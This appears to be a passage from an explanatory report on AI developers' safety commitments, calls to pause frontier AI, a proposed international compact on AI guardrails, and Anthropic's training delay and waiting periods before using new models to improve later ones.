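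Its rivals had already allowed for competition in their policies. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 called for a halt to development at its highest level of risk until the company had defined adequate safeguards. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Meta said in its framework of February 2025 that it would stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. Each company decides for itself when a model meets its conditions for stopping development.

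### Calls to stop, and what has slowed down

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his AI company, xAI, that July. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

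In a statement of October 2025, the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio signed again, as did fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. Their support shows that the worry crosses political lines, but they don't control the laboratories.

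The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a more modest proposal on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for an international "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
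- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would directly limit training data, context length or inference speed. A strict version of the first could do so indirectly, if officials concluded that people can't step in when an agent writes 750 tokens a second.

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This is the clearest case so far of a developer slowing training itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security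 problems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

A six-week delay matters in a close race, but it has little effect on the growth of training data. If a developer's data doubles every year and a half, as DeepSeek's roughly did, the delay leaves it with about 5% less data at any given date. The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, progress that used to take six months would take a little over three, or about four and a half with the delay.

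Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research to improve later ones, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that Claude would need six more generations once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add 12 weeks. Waits of the recommended length would add a year to a year and a half, close to the extra time Amodei says he wants.

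Most other limits on scaling have little to do with safety promises. Copyright claims make text more expensive, the cost of memory limits context, and a shortage of chips limits fast inference. American export controls restrict the computing power available to Chinese developers, but they are meant to preserve an American lead and don't stop American companies from scaling.

### Whether the arguments are excuses

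Safety advocates point out that nearly all of these arguments lead to the conclusion that suits the companies' business. The argument from competition may also be self-fulfilling, since each developer that races because of its rivals gives those rivals a reason to race too.

One test of a developer's sincerity is whether it supports rules that would also bind its rivals, since such rules would remove the excuse of competition. Amodei passes at least in part, because he proposes a law that would require outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI can improve itself, and control the pace of the most advanced development. But a company can sincerely want such a law and still do too little while it waits for one. Amodei's own waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest he recommends.

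How developers divide their staff and computing power is stronger evidence, but they publish little about it. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but that phrase is too vague to allow a comparison with the rest of its work. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

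In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI had well over a thousand employees at the time. The count excludes staff working on security, misuse and the behaviour of current products, and it is now more than two years old. Anthropic recently postponed one training run, which freed people to work on security, so companies still seem to have some choice in how they divide their staff.
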